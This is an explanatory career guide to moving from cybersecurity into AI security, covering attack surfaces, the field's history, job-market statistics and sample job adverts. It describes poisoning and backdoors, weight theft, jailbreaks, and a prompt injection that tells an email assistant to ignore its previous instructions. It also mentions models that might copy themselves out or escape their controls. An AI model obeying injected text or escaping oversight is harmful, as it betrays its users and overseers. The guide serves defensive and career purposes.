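# Moving from cybersecurity into AI security: jobs, skills, training and hiring

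## What AI security is and how it became a career

AI security means protecting artificial intelligence systems from theft, manipulation and misuse. It covers the models, their training data, and the software and hardware that run them. Most of its practices come from information security, the older field of protecting computers, networks and records from unauthorized access. Large technology companies began to form dedicated AI security teams around 2018. Employers now include frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), government institutes, specialist start-ups, and ordinary businesses that offer their customers a chatbot.

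### Security, safety, and AI as a tool

AI security is easily confused with two neighbouring fields that have similar names. AI for security means using AI tools to do conventional security work, such as sorting alerts or finding flaws in software. AI safety is the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether or not anyone is attacking them.

An engineer works in AI security if she controls which staff and machines at a frontier lab can open the model's files. A bank analyst who sets up a language model to sort each night's intrusion alerts works in AI for security, because she is using the model to defend the bank's network. A researcher who measures how often a medical chatbot gives ordinary patients a wrong dose works in AI safety, because the chatbot can hurt patients who mean no harm.

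In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended, using the example of a message sent over a bad line. Noise may garble the message, so the sender adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the two agree. This catches accidental errors but not an attacker, who can change the text and recalculate the number to match. To stop the attacker, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Both problems involve a corrupted message, but they require different tools and people with different expertise.

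Job adverts don't keep to this distinction, partly because the field has no agreed terminology. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company's staff complain of inconsistent definitions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from staff of the security firm Irregular, the research institute RAND and others, defines AI security broadly enough to include "using AI to strengthen defensive cyber tools", which is AI for security. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver observes that people in policy have recently started using "AI security" in place of "AI safety". 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice and runs a job board for the field, notes in its 2026 review *AI security* that many jobs under that name look more like conventional security work with AI tools.

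Security and safety work also overlap, and a job on Microsoft's AI red team involves both. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker, with the owner's permission. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team does this, but it also plays the part of harmless users who stumble on a failure, and it looks for hate speech and self-harm content as well as leaked data.

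It is harder to classify cases where a model misbehaves without anyone directing it to, for example by copying itself to an outside server. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety because no malicious person is behind them, but Gekker and colleagues count containing malicious AI agents as security because the work uses information-security techniques. An employer could fairly advertise the same job under either name, so the list of duties is a better guide than the title. If the recruit will be protecting a model, or something built on one, the job is AI security.

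### Where an attacker can get at an AI product

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer-service agent that answers questions about orders, looks things up in the company's manuals and returns policy, and can issue refunds. The agent runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text and can also follow instructions and use tools.

The model is trained on a vast collection of text, to which the retailer may have added its own old support conversations. Someone who can slip material into this training data can poison it by planting examples that make the finished model misbehave. This may create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes harmful behaviour only when the model receives a particular input.

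Training turns data into weights, the numbers a model learns, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. 80,000 Hours describes ways to steal weights, ranging from reading signals that leak out of the chips to an employee copying files to a personal account. A thief who has the weights can produce a version of the model without the safeguards.

Serving software carries each customer's message to the model and returns the answer. Most of it is ordinary web software with the usual weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and unpatched libraries. It also lets the public send text to the model, and some people will try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

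To answer a question about a broken table leg, the agent also retrieves documents, such as the manual and perhaps the customer's earlier emails. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that summarises a user's email. Without using the assistant directly, a scammer sends the user a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant shows the link, and the user may click on it. The attack works because LLMs often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are processing.

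The product is an AI agent because its model plans and acts through tools, such as a browser or, here, the refund system. The weakness at this point is excessive permissions, meaning access beyond what the task needs. If the agent can refund any order of any size, one successful injection could cost the company a great deal of money. Restricting it to the order under discussion, with a cap on the amount, limits the loss to the price of that order at most. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the priorities they scored. The exact rank deserves little weight, because the scores came from a workshop of 14 people and one of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

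Real attacks tend to involve several of these points. In one operation Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers first used prompts in a language that was rare in the model's training data to learn which internal functions the application contained. They then planted an injection that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand. Much of the rest, from reconnaissance to data theft, would be familiar to a conventional penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems.

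The retailer probably rents its model from a lab rather than training its own. The lab then has to protect the weights and most of the training data, while the retailer has to protect the documents, the permissions and much of the serving software. So a security job at a lab and one at a lab's customer can involve very different daily work, even if they have the same title.

### The first teams, 2018 to 2024

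Before chatbots, AI security meant adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. These models did narrow jobs such as recognising images or spotting fraud. In a typical attack, called evasion, an attacker might alter a piece of malware until a detector classified it as harmless.

It is unclear which company had the first AI red team. Bullwinkel and colleagues date Microsoft's official team to 2018. But in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, who also worked at Microsoft, credited Facebook with the first AI red team in industry. Siva Kumar co-wrote both papers.

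There was hardly any demand outside the big technology companies. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed machine-learning developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Five of the 28 had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Six were ready to assign staff to it, all of them large organisations or government bodies. One analyst, busy with phishing and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic". The sample leaned towards finance, health care, government and security, where organisations have more reason than most to worry, so the wider economy was probably even less prepared.

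Most of the people who did the work in those years came from machine learning. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that runs events at the large annual hacker conference DEF CON, says Sven Cattell founded it in 2018. Cattell has a doctorate in algebraic topology and had built malware-detection models at the software company Elastic. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, most members used AI for security, building detectors for malware, spam and intrusions. Employers later hired more and more of them for their knowledge of how models behave under attack. By 2022, a growing number of machine-learning people were learning security, but few security people had learned machine learning. That year NVIDIA, which was expanding its own red team, ran a competition with the village at DEF CON to help fill that gap.

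ChatGPT, released in November 2022, opened AI security contests to people without specialist skills. The earlier Malware Evasion Contest had required machine learning and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and AI Village called the participation "excellent, but not broad". In August 2023, AI Village and its partners invited the public at DEF CON to attack language models from companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. AI Village reports that about 2,200 people came, and players could win some of the challenges with a single typed message. The White House had backed the event. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, an official's account of the event, Mislove (2023) presented it as proof that the security industry's practice of outside testing could be applied to AI at scale.

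The job also widened inside companies. That same month, Microsoft described AI red teaming as an umbrella term for testing both security and harmful output. By October 2024, its team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, far too many to test by hand alone, and had written its own software to automate part of the work.

### The career path on paper, 2019 to 2026

A second group came to the same field out of concern about catastrophic risks. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about security careers for people who wanted to reduce such risks. They expected states and other well-funded attackers to try to steal the work of leading AI projects, and feared that theft would give reckless people powerful systems or speed up a race between developers. They also thought dangerous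 biological research needed protection.

Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, but had not found one. Senior professionals kept telling Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a seller's market, with pay of six to seven figures, and the post matched no recognised job title. So they suggested that people with a technical background who already cared about catastrophic risk learn security, ideally on a strong team at a company like Google or in an agency like America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. They added that the training would be hard and that nobody should start it unless they were comfortable with the risk of finding no such job at the end.

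They put current demand at roughly 3 to 15 people, forecast that it would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and thought a figure above 75 was at least plausible. Chaver, who works for the same grantmaker under its new name, Coefficient Giving, has since estimated that about 120 people have significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure against existential risk, the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full time. This suggests the forecast was sound, or perhaps a little low, though the two numbers measure different things. The forecast was of jobs that employers would want to fill, including in biosecurity, while Chaver counted people already contributing to a shortlist of AI problems that excludes red teaming. Chaver also called the investigation behind the estimate relatively shallow.

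By 2023 the idea had become official advice. *Information security in high-impact areas* (Bloomfield, 2023), a career review for 80,000 Hours, treated security as a support function, comparable to operations, that keeps an important organisation running. It recommended defensive posts, with duties such as laptop security, cloud administration and managing staff accounts. Its opening example, the phishing email that exposed the messages of Hillary Clinton's campaign chair in 2016, fits this kind of work. The review listed AI labs as one kind of employer among several, alongside biological researchers, foundations and governments, and its only advice on machine learning was to consider taking at least one course.

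In April that year, 80,000 Hours added information security to its list of priority career paths. In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, the charity gave reasons similar to those of 2019: attackers might steal the details of a powerful model or the instructions for a dangerous virus, and AI labs in particular said they found these jobs hard to fill. It also noted that anyone who didn't get such a job would still have gained marketable skills.

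The 2026 review by 80,000 Hours describes a different job, centred on the AI system itself. It opens with Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release the company delayed because of its ability to find security holes, whereas Bloomfield began with a stolen password. Security workers now have to protect the AI system from thieves and saboteurs, and also guard against the system itself, which might escape its controls and act as an intruder. The review adds a third kind of work, verification, which means building technology that lets companies and governments check what others are training and running, so that an agreement to limit AI could hold. It no longer lists biological laboratories as employers.

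The intended reader of this career advice has also changed. In 2019 it was someone committed to a cause who might learn security. Now it is a working security professional, whom 80,000 Hours urges to start applying for jobs immediately because AI is easier to learn than security. The charity limits its advice to work that could prevent a catastrophe. Its list of employers consists of frontier labs, government institutes, RAND and small research groups, and omits ordinary companies such as a furniture retailer that needs someone to secure its AI refund agent.

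## Which jobs exist and how strong demand is

Someone moving from conventional security can aim for six broad kinds of AI security job. Employers use titles loosely, so the table groups the jobs by daily work.

| Role | Daily work | Typical employer | Nearest conventional job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI red teamer | Attacks models and the products built on them, then reports what worked and how to fix it | Frontier labs, large technology companies, specialist testing firms | Penetration tester |
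| AI or machine-learning (ML) security engineer | Builds the defences of an AI product, such as limits on what an agent may do and checks on the data it reads | Companies that build products on models | Application or cloud security engineer |
| Lab infrastructure security engineer | Controls and monitors access to the weights and to the clusters of chips that train and run models | Frontier labs and their computing suppliers | Infrastructure security engineer |
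| AI security architect | Decides, before anyone builds a system, which data and tools its models may reach | Large companies with many AI projects | Security architect |
| AI governance and risk lead | Writes the policy on AI use, assesses each system and shows auditors that staff follow the rules | Banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations | Manager in governance, risk and compliance (GRC) |
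| Policy or verification specialist | Drafts security rules for AI, or develops ways to check that developers obey them | Governments, think tanks, small research groups | Security policy adviser, hardware security engineer or cryptographer |

At the furniture retailer, an architect would decide that the refund agent may act only on the order under discussion. A security engineer would build that limit into the refund system, and a red teamer would try to get the agent to refund a different order. The governance lead would record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. A mid-sized retailer is unlikely to hire four people for this. One engineer probably does most of the work, and an outside firm does the testing.

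The job at a frontier lab resembles running security for a large cloud provider, except that the engineer also has to treat the model as a possible intruder. Chaver's examples include monitoring the network boundary, tracking computing use, keeping models in sandboxes (sealed environments) and planning how to respond to incidents. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI system may have wider access than any single employee and can act faster than people can intervene, so tools designed to catch a dishonest employee might miss it.

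Policy and verification are two jobs that share employers. According to 80,000 Hours, a verification specialist might develop chip packaging that reveals tampering, or cryptographic signatures that let a chip prove its identity and location to a registry. A policy specialist drafts the rules and explains to officials what the technology can and can't do. A small organisation can have a large effect in this field. According to Chaver, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank) was the first to publicly promote location checks for chips. The US government's AI action plan later mentioned the idea, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

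### Which titles to search for

The SANS Institute (2026), a company that sells security training, screened 10,643 job postings in September 2026 for a careers guide and sorted the AI work it found into ten roles. Employers hire for four of these under dedicated titles: AI/ML security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI governance and security risk lead, and AI security architect. Another five are existing security jobs with added AI duties, and the guide lists the titles to search for. No employer has yet given the tenth role a name.

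According to the SANS Institute, most of this market is in jobs that security staff already do, such as penetration tester, incident responder or analyst in a security operations centre (SOC, the team that watches a company's systems for intrusions). A job alert for "AI security engineer" will therefore miss much of the work. For some people, the quickest way in may be to ask their current employer for the AI duties.

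SANS has a commercial interest in these ten roles, because it matches each one to a course it sells and an exam from GIAC, its certification body. The four titles are still well supported, because SANS read an open posting on a public hiring system for every employer it names. SANS itself chose which courses to match to the roles, so the matches don't show that employers ask for those courses.

The guide is also a clear improvement on its predecessor, *AI Cybersecurity Careers* (Lee, 2025). Lee labelled roles with terms such as "high volume" and promised early adopters "exceptional advancement opportunities". One of the roles was an analyst who uses AI agents to turn reports of new attacks into searches of clients' networks, which is using AI for security rather than securing AI.

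The SANS job tracker that accompanies the new guide still mixes the two fields. Geller (2026), in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, reports that the tracker shows businesses seeking hundreds of AI security specialists, in roles from AI governance to directing AI tools in a SOC. Other SANS figures are much higher. Its press release *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) cites more than 2,500 active postings in March for AI/ML security engineers alone, and ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* repeats a SANS claim of thousands of AI security vacancies on LinkedIn in Britain. Job-site searches tend to return duplicates and loosely related adverts, which a person can discard by opening each posting. The tracker's hundreds are best treated as a minimum and the thousands as a generous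 maximum.

### Why one count of postings rises and another falls

Two counts of cybersecurity job postings, published within two months of each other in 2026, disagree about whether demand is growing. *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (August 2026) comes from the AI Workforce Consortium, an eleven-company group that Cisco founded. Its members include Google, IBM and Microsoft, which sell AI products, and the group aims to train 130 million people. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) comes from CyberSN, a staffing firm that sells workforce data.

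| | Cisco's consortium | CyberSN |
|---|---|---|
| Months counted | October 2025 to March 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Compared with | The same months a year earlier | The same months a year earlier |
| Countries | The G7 | United States |
| Source of postings | Indeed, a job site | JobSpikr, a data provider, with duplicates removed |
| All cybersecurity postings | Up 9.5% | Down 26.4%, to 235,786 |
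| Share that mentions or requires AI | 28.5%, up from 14.2% | 14.6%, down from 15.1% |

CyberSN's count fell during the same half-year in which the consortium's count rose, so the fact that their periods overlap for only three months probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Subtracting CyberSN's nine-month totals from its full-year totals leaves about 93,200 US postings for the last quarter of 2024 and 72,100 for the last quarter of 2025, a fall of 23%. Its counts for January, February and March 2026 were also each below those for the same month of 2025.

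Geography probably explains some of the gap, since the G7 also includes Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. But to explain all of it, postings in those countries would have had to grow quickly. If US employers had placed half of all G7 postings and then cut theirs by a fifth, postings in the other six countries would have had to grow by almost 40% to produce the consortium's total.

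The remaining difference is how each body collects and cleans its data. An employer may advertise one vacancy in five cities, or post it again every month until someone takes the job. Each copy adds to the total unless somebody removes it, so a change in how often employers repost can look like a change in hiring. Indeed and JobSpikr also gather different sets of adverts, and CyberSN sorts each posting by the work it describes, so the two counts may use different definitions of a cybersecurity job. CyberSN's older reports may not be comparable with its new one either. *Which Top Cybersecurity Role of 2024 Was Featured in 64,000+ Job Postings?* (Crouse, 2025) describes an earlier edition that pooled about 30 job boards.

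The 26.4% fall in the United States is less alarming than it looks. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) notes that 2025 was an unusually strong year and that the 2026 figure is only about 4% below that of 2024. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) adds that the three quarters of 2026 stayed within 1.5% of one another, which CyberSN's researchers take as a sign that demand has settled at a lower level. They can't tell whether employers want fewer people or whether 2025 was the exception. The safest assumption for someone in the United States is a flat market with more competition than a year ago. The consortium's figures give some reason to think that other G7 countries are doing better, but the consortium doesn't break its total down by country.

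### What "AI skills" means in an advert

The two counts also differ on AI. In the consortium's data, the share of postings that require AI skills doubled in a year. In CyberSN's data, the share that mentions AI or machine learning barely changed over the nine months, although it had reached 20% by September. Demand for AI skills may well be rising, but one dataset is weak evidence that it has doubled.

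Neither figure measures demand for AI security. The consortium identifies AI skills by searching job adverts for keywords, and this method can't distinguish an engineer who protects a model from an analyst who uses one to sort alerts. Most of the new skills it lists for SOC analysts involve using AI, such as supervising AI agents and checking their output. Only a few, such as recognising prompt injection, belong to AI security.

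The consortium also examined the cybersecurity adverts most concerned with AI, those about AI agents. Only 42% of them asked for skill in securing models and 27% for AI red teaming, while 55% asked for Python automation and 46% for prompt writing.

Judging roughly from CyberSN's figures, the specialist market is small. Zorz reports about 2,400 US postings for AI security engineers in the nine months, which is roughly 1% of all cybersecurity postings and about 7% of the roughly 34,000 that mention AI. The true share is higher because some red teamers and governance leads are listed under other headings, but it would have to be several times higher for AI security jobs to make up most of the postings that mention AI.

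This market is small but growing fast. Postings for AI security engineers rose by 268%, which implies there were about 650 in the same months of 2025, while nine of the ten branches of security that CyberSN tracks shrank. A large percentage rise can still mean very few jobs. The consortium reports a 453% rise in postings for digital forensics analysts and presents the AI forensics expert, who investigates AI systems after they fail, as an emerging role, but it found only 197 forensics adverts across the G7 that asked for AI skills in a year.

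### Experienced and junior applicants

In the consortium's data, postings with a junior title grew by 5.9%, about as fast as most of the market, while postings with a senior title grew by 65%. Senior titles made up 6.7% of postings and junior titles 0.7%. The other 92.6% had neither and grew by an estimated 5% to 7%, based on the published figures. The gap between senior and junior growth is therefore weak evidence that employers have lost interest in beginners.

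Job titles are also a poor measure of experience. The consortium concedes that employers choose titles partly for marketing, but it used them because only some adverts state the years of experience required. CyberSN classes 9.5% of US postings as entry level, many times the consortium's share of junior titles. If the two markets are at all alike, most junior jobs don't have "junior" in the title.

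The *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report by SANS*, published in March, gives better evidence that employers want experience. SANS and GIAC surveyed 947 people, most of them security leaders and more than half in North America. Asked which level was hardest to recruit, 27% chose experts with at least 15 years' experience, 22% chose people with 10 to 15 years, and 23% chose people with 5 to 10. Only 4% chose entry level. Posts that are easy to fill usually attract many applicants, so these answers suggest that someone with a decade in conventional security has better prospects than a graduate with a new AI qualification.

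Job postings are less encouraging for managers. CyberSN counted 2,832 US postings for chief information security officers (CISOs), down from 4,632 a year earlier, and postings for security managers fell by about a quarter. But CISO postings rose 19.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Of the six role families, governance is the most open to people with little experience. CyberSN classes 24% of GRC postings as entry level, compared with 10% in offensive security and 7% in defence. GRC's share of all US postings has risen since 2023, from 9.4% to 14.8%. But Zorz attributes much of that gain to privacy and cybersecurity lawyers, so the rise is not a sign that AI governance is booming.

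### What automation does to these jobs

AI is taking over some of the work that security staff do now, which affects both the job a reader might leave and the one they might take. When SANS and GIAC asked which roles AI was affecting, 32% of respondents chose SOC and security analysts, 26% chose threat intelligence analysts, and 22% chose incident responders. Red teamers and penetration testers came last, at 15%, and 39% of respondents chose none.

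These answers show which roles are losing routine work to AI, but they are weak evidence of how many people have lost their jobs. SANS calls them role reductions, and SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) reported them as job losses, but the graph's title in the full report describes roles where AI is changing the mix of tasks. Only 16% of respondents named a smaller workforce among AI's effects, while 49% reported less time spent on manual analysis. The loss of routine work still matters for beginners, because most analysts used to learn to judge alerts by sorting them.

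In the same survey, 34% of organisations that were adding roles had filled a post for an AI or machine-learning security specialist, 32% for an AI security engineer, 30% for an AI governance analyst and 23% for an AI red team specialist. These shares are hard to reconcile with only about 2,400 US adverts for AI security engineers in nine months, unless many organisations gave the new roles to existing staff. That would fit the SANS guide's description of old jobs with new duties.

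Penetration testers are probably more exposed than the survey suggests. It came out in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds security flaws. According to 80,000 Hours, the team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in all of the previous year. CyberSN's count of postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half over the year, much more than the market as a whole. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, it fell by another 27%. Postings for red teamers fell by 12%, while postings for application security engineers, who help developers write and repair secure software, rose by 10%.

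This is consistent with companies leaving more of the search for flaws to AI and hiring people to deal with the results. A single quarter's job adverts can't establish that, and employers may have cut testing for other reasons. But Cisco's consortium expects the same shift. It argues that security teams used to organise their work around a scarcity of new findings and will now have more than they can sort. Testers who mainly produce long lists of bugs have the most to lose, while those who can tell which three of 500 findings would let an attacker reach the customer database should remain useful for longer.

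AI red teaming is exposed to the same pressure, since a model can write thousands of attack prompts and Microsoft's team had automated part of its testing by 2024. People still have to decide what counts as a failure for each product and notice attacks that nobody thought to automate. Jobs restricting access to systems and data look safer, because attackers can use the same flaw-finding models, and defenders therefore have to assume that some of their software is already open to attack and limit what an intruder could reach. But AI can also write much of the code and configuration for this work, so one engineer may soon do the work of several.

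### Where more people are needed

The number of adverts shows where employers will pay. Some people moving into the field also want to know where one more person would reduce the most risk, and advisers disagree about how much an extra red teamer would help.

Chaver, of the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks AI red teaming is important but relatively well supplied with money, people and attention, and so doesn't recommend it as a top priority. Chaver would rather see people protect AI infrastructure, and names five neglected problems:

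- keeping models and their weights safe from theft and tampering
- controlling who may use a powerful model, to prevent misuse
- verifying what others are doing with their chips
- using AI workers safely when nobody can be sure of their loyalty
- detecting and stopping a model that runs outside its developer's control

The estimate of about 120 contributors covers all five. Chaver puts 30 to 40 of them on the strictest protection for model weights, 5 to 15 on permissions and monitoring for AI workers, and 1 to 5 on models that escape control. The estimate for defending critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks, which isn't on the list, is 150 to 200.

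These numbers are rough. The ranges for the five problems add up to anything from about 90 to 150 people. Chaver listed organisations, guessed how many people at each worked on relevant projects, and warned that the list probably left out research that isn't public. This omission could matter most at the frontier labs, which have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights. Competently running access control at a lab might also not count as advancing the field, even though it is the job a reader of this advice would apply for.

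A neglected problem may also have few employers. Chaver describes organisations that build security technology outside the labs as underdeveloped and often missing. The security that customers currently buy can fall far short of what is needed to keep out a determined state. Someone who takes the advice may have to join a lab, find a grant or start a company. Chaver also raises objections to the whole programme, including that a superintelligent AI could get round any security and that better security might help to concentrate power.

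80,000 Hours largely agrees about the shortages. It says demand is strongest in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for the few people who know both security and machine learning in depth. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Chaver helped with the charity's review. But 80,000 Hours also counts red teaming among the especially valuable skills, and says that many engineering and defence jobs involve breaking through a model's defences.

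Employers are hiring red teamers. AI red team engineer is one of the four titles that SANS found in use, and Geller puts red teaming first in the headline on the new tracker. This is consistent with Chaver's argument that a field where companies already pay for the work has less need for people who choose jobs for their effect on catastrophic risk. Red teaming is the natural first target for a penetration tester who wants a job in AI security soon. Cloud, hardware and national-security specialists can make better use of their knowledge on the labs' infrastructure teams, where both Chaver and 80,000 Hours see a shortage.

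Infrastructure security also involves offensive work. Chaver writes that organisations building defences for the labs need people with state-level attack skills to test those defences. 80,000 Hours wants red teamers to test weight protection and verification systems as well as models. A penetration tester who has broken into well-defended networks could therefore stay in offensive work and still help with the neglected problems by attacking the systems around the model.

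## What employers ask for and how they select

Sixteen job adverts open in 2026 show what seven employers want from people in AI security or closely related work. Six are from Anthropic, two each from Microsoft, Citi, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, and one each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They lean towards AI labs and offensive security work, and none is for a governance job. They also show only what employers wished for, and the people hired may have met half the requirements.

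### Red-team jobs at the labs

Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) offers $320,000 to $405,000 for attacking the company's products as a criminal would, through payment fraud and manipulated accounts as well as technical flaws. The minimum qualifications are:

- experience in penetration testing, red teaming or application security
- experience of jailbreaking models and of finding prompt injections in large agent systems
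- strong skills in web security, with tools such as Burp Suite, which intercepts and alters web traffic
- experience of automating tests, including with frameworks made for LLMs
- a record of finding new kinds of attack and of combining several flaws into one
- a public body of work, such as CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws), blog posts or published bug reports
- clear writing and speaking

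Adversarial machine learning is only preferred. An applicant needs to have attacked models and agents, but doesn't need a research background in the subject.

The public work may be the hardest item for a penetration tester to provide, because the reports usually belong to the client and even ten years of excellent confidential work can leave nothing to link to. Anthropic also values experience in preventing fraud and abuse, which few penetration testers have but someone from a payments company might.

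OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* is a more senior job, paying $347,000 to $490,000 plus equity. The engineer will test agents such as Codex, which writes code, and OpenAI wants at least seven years of hands-on offensive security experience. The listed qualifications include experience with prompt injection, unsafe tool use and confused deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf, as when a hidden message gets the furniture retailer's agent to refund somebody else's order. Most of the other qualifications are conventional, such as experience with code review, cloud platforms and the pipelines that build and release software. A background in AI or data science is a bonus.

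Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) requires more knowledge of models. Applicants must know how LLMs and agents work and must have developed exploits for generative models, for example by extracting training data. But the required five years of experience can be in red teaming, offensive security or adversarial machine learning, so a researcher who has never broken into a network could qualify. The salary is $174,000 to $253,000, with a 15% target bonus and equity.

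Job titles can be misleading, so it helps to read the full description. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* builds agents that do offensive security, though the title sounds like a job testing agents. That makes the role AI for security.

### Lab jobs that need little or no AI

Anthropic asks for much less knowledge of AI in jobs protecting its own networks and machines. Its *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* role, which pays $300,000 to $320,000, involves simulating advanced attackers against the company's cloud systems, staff devices and servers. The role requires five years of red teaming, strong programming, and deep expertise in at least two of five areas: macOS, Linux, cloud security, build pipelines, and Kubernetes (software that manages large groups of containers), but experience testing AI systems is optional.

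Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* secures the company's AI clusters and earns $320,000 to $405,000. The main requirement is 5 to 15+ years of software engineering. Anthropic also wants a keen interest in AI safety but doesn't mention machine-learning experience. Its *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) earns the same salary and looks for flaws in firmware and in the checks that prove nobody has tampered with a server. None of the job's nine minimum qualifications concerns AI.

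Chaver and 80,000 Hours see a shortage of people in this kind of infrastructure work, so lacking a machine learning background is a poor reason for an experienced cloud or hardware specialist not to apply.

Two research posts at Anthropic ask for experience in technical research or machine learning. The *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* post has the widest pay range, $320,000 to $850,000, presumably because senior recruits would set the research strategy. The team measures how well models can hack and builds AI tools for defenders, so much of the work is AI for security. Applicants need deep security expertise, strong Python and experience of technical research with LLM agents or other autonomous systems. The *Research Engineer* on the cybersecurity reinforcement-learning team trains models to write secure code and repair flaws, and earns $300,000 to $405,000. The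 main list of qualifications for that post includes experience with machine learning.

### Microsoft, governments and banks

Two adverts from Microsoft's AI division have the same pay range but very different requirements. One is for a *Member of Technical Staff*, a security engineer who builds defences for Copilot, the company's assistant. Microsoft requires six years of relevant experience with a bachelor's degree, four with a master's or three with a doctorate, and accepts equivalent experience. It prefers, but does not require, coding and familiarity with attacks on AI. It also prefers experience with AI platforms, but accepts "the ability to ramp up quickly" instead.

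Microsoft AI's *Principal Product Manager, AI Model Security* decides which attacks the company's models must withstand and helps decide whether they are ready for release. Microsoft requires hands-on experience with machine-learning systems and deep familiarity with threats to LLMs, which applicants may have gained through a job, red teaming or research. Microsoft also specifies that "This is not a safety role (we have one)," a distinction between security and safety that many employers blur.

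Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, is looking for researchers for its *Misuse Red Team*. It wants hands-on research experience with LLMs and papers in leading machine-learning journals or conferences, and treats red teaming experience as an extra. A security engineer without publications has a better chance at the institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* role, which involves protecting the institute's own platform. For that role, the institute cares more about "engineering ability, security instinct, and trajectory than a long security CV". This favours people who write production software, which many penetration testers don't.

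The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), accepted expertise in any one of three areas for its agent-security team: building software that trains, runs or evaluates AI models; research in adversarial machine learning or deep learning; or finding and mitigating cybersecurity threats. So a conventional security specialist could qualify without a record in machine learning. CAISI's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 and closed after 20 days in February. By the end of September, the center had become CAISSI and none of its teams was hiring.

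Outside the labs and governments, Citi's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Offensive Security Analyst* (2026) is probably the most realistic target for a working penetration tester. The bank wants practical experience in application testing or red teaming, plus what it calls AI literacy. This means having used LLM tools seriously and understanding how models handle context, tools and retrieved documents well enough to see where they might fail. Familiarity with Garak or PyRIT, two tools for testing models, is "a real plus", and Citi counts experiments done at home. The pay is $87,280 to $212,160, and the most junior grade requires at least five years' experience.

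Citi advertised openings on four teams in *Artificial Intelligence Security Specialist USA* (2026), with salaries from $109,120 to $265,080. It would consider candidates with depth in at least one of AI engineering, offensive security, detection engineering, software engineering or security research. In London, Citi has asked for expertise in application security and "a relentless passion to learn more about AI security".

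JPMorgan Chase appears to take a similar view. Its *Lead Security Engineer -AI Red Team* posting lists AI red-teaming expertise as a preferred qualification, even though the job is AI red teaming. The bank's *Lead Security Engineer*, a red-team post in its AI security group, pays up to $260,000.

Citi, a global bank, has given AI tools to more than 180,000 employees and can employ specialists to secure those tools. A furniture retailer with one AI agent may never advertise an AI security job.

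### How the requirements compare

These tables cover nine of the jobs. "Preferred" means that the employer lists the item as an extra.

| Job | Security experience | Programming | Machine learning and AI | Public work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Safeguards red team | Penetration testing, red teaming or application security | Test automation | Jailbreaking and prompt injection; adversarial machine learning preferred | Required |
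| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | Deep expertise | Strong Python | Research with LLM agents or autonomous systems | Contest or bug bounty record preferred |
| Anthropic, software security | Leading security projects | 5–15+ years | Interest in AI safety | Not listed |
| OpenAI, agent products | 7+ years, offensive | Excellent | Attacks on AI systems; AI background preferred | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, agentic red team | 5 years, or the same in adversarial machine learning | Preferred | LLM architectures and exploits | Not listed |
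| Microsoft AI, Copilot security | 3–6+ years, depending on degree | Preferred | Preferred | Not listed |
| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | Preferred | Research code | Hands-on LLM research | Peer-reviewed papers |
| CAISI, agent security | One of three accepted backgrounds | One of three accepted backgrounds | One of three accepted backgrounds | Not listed |
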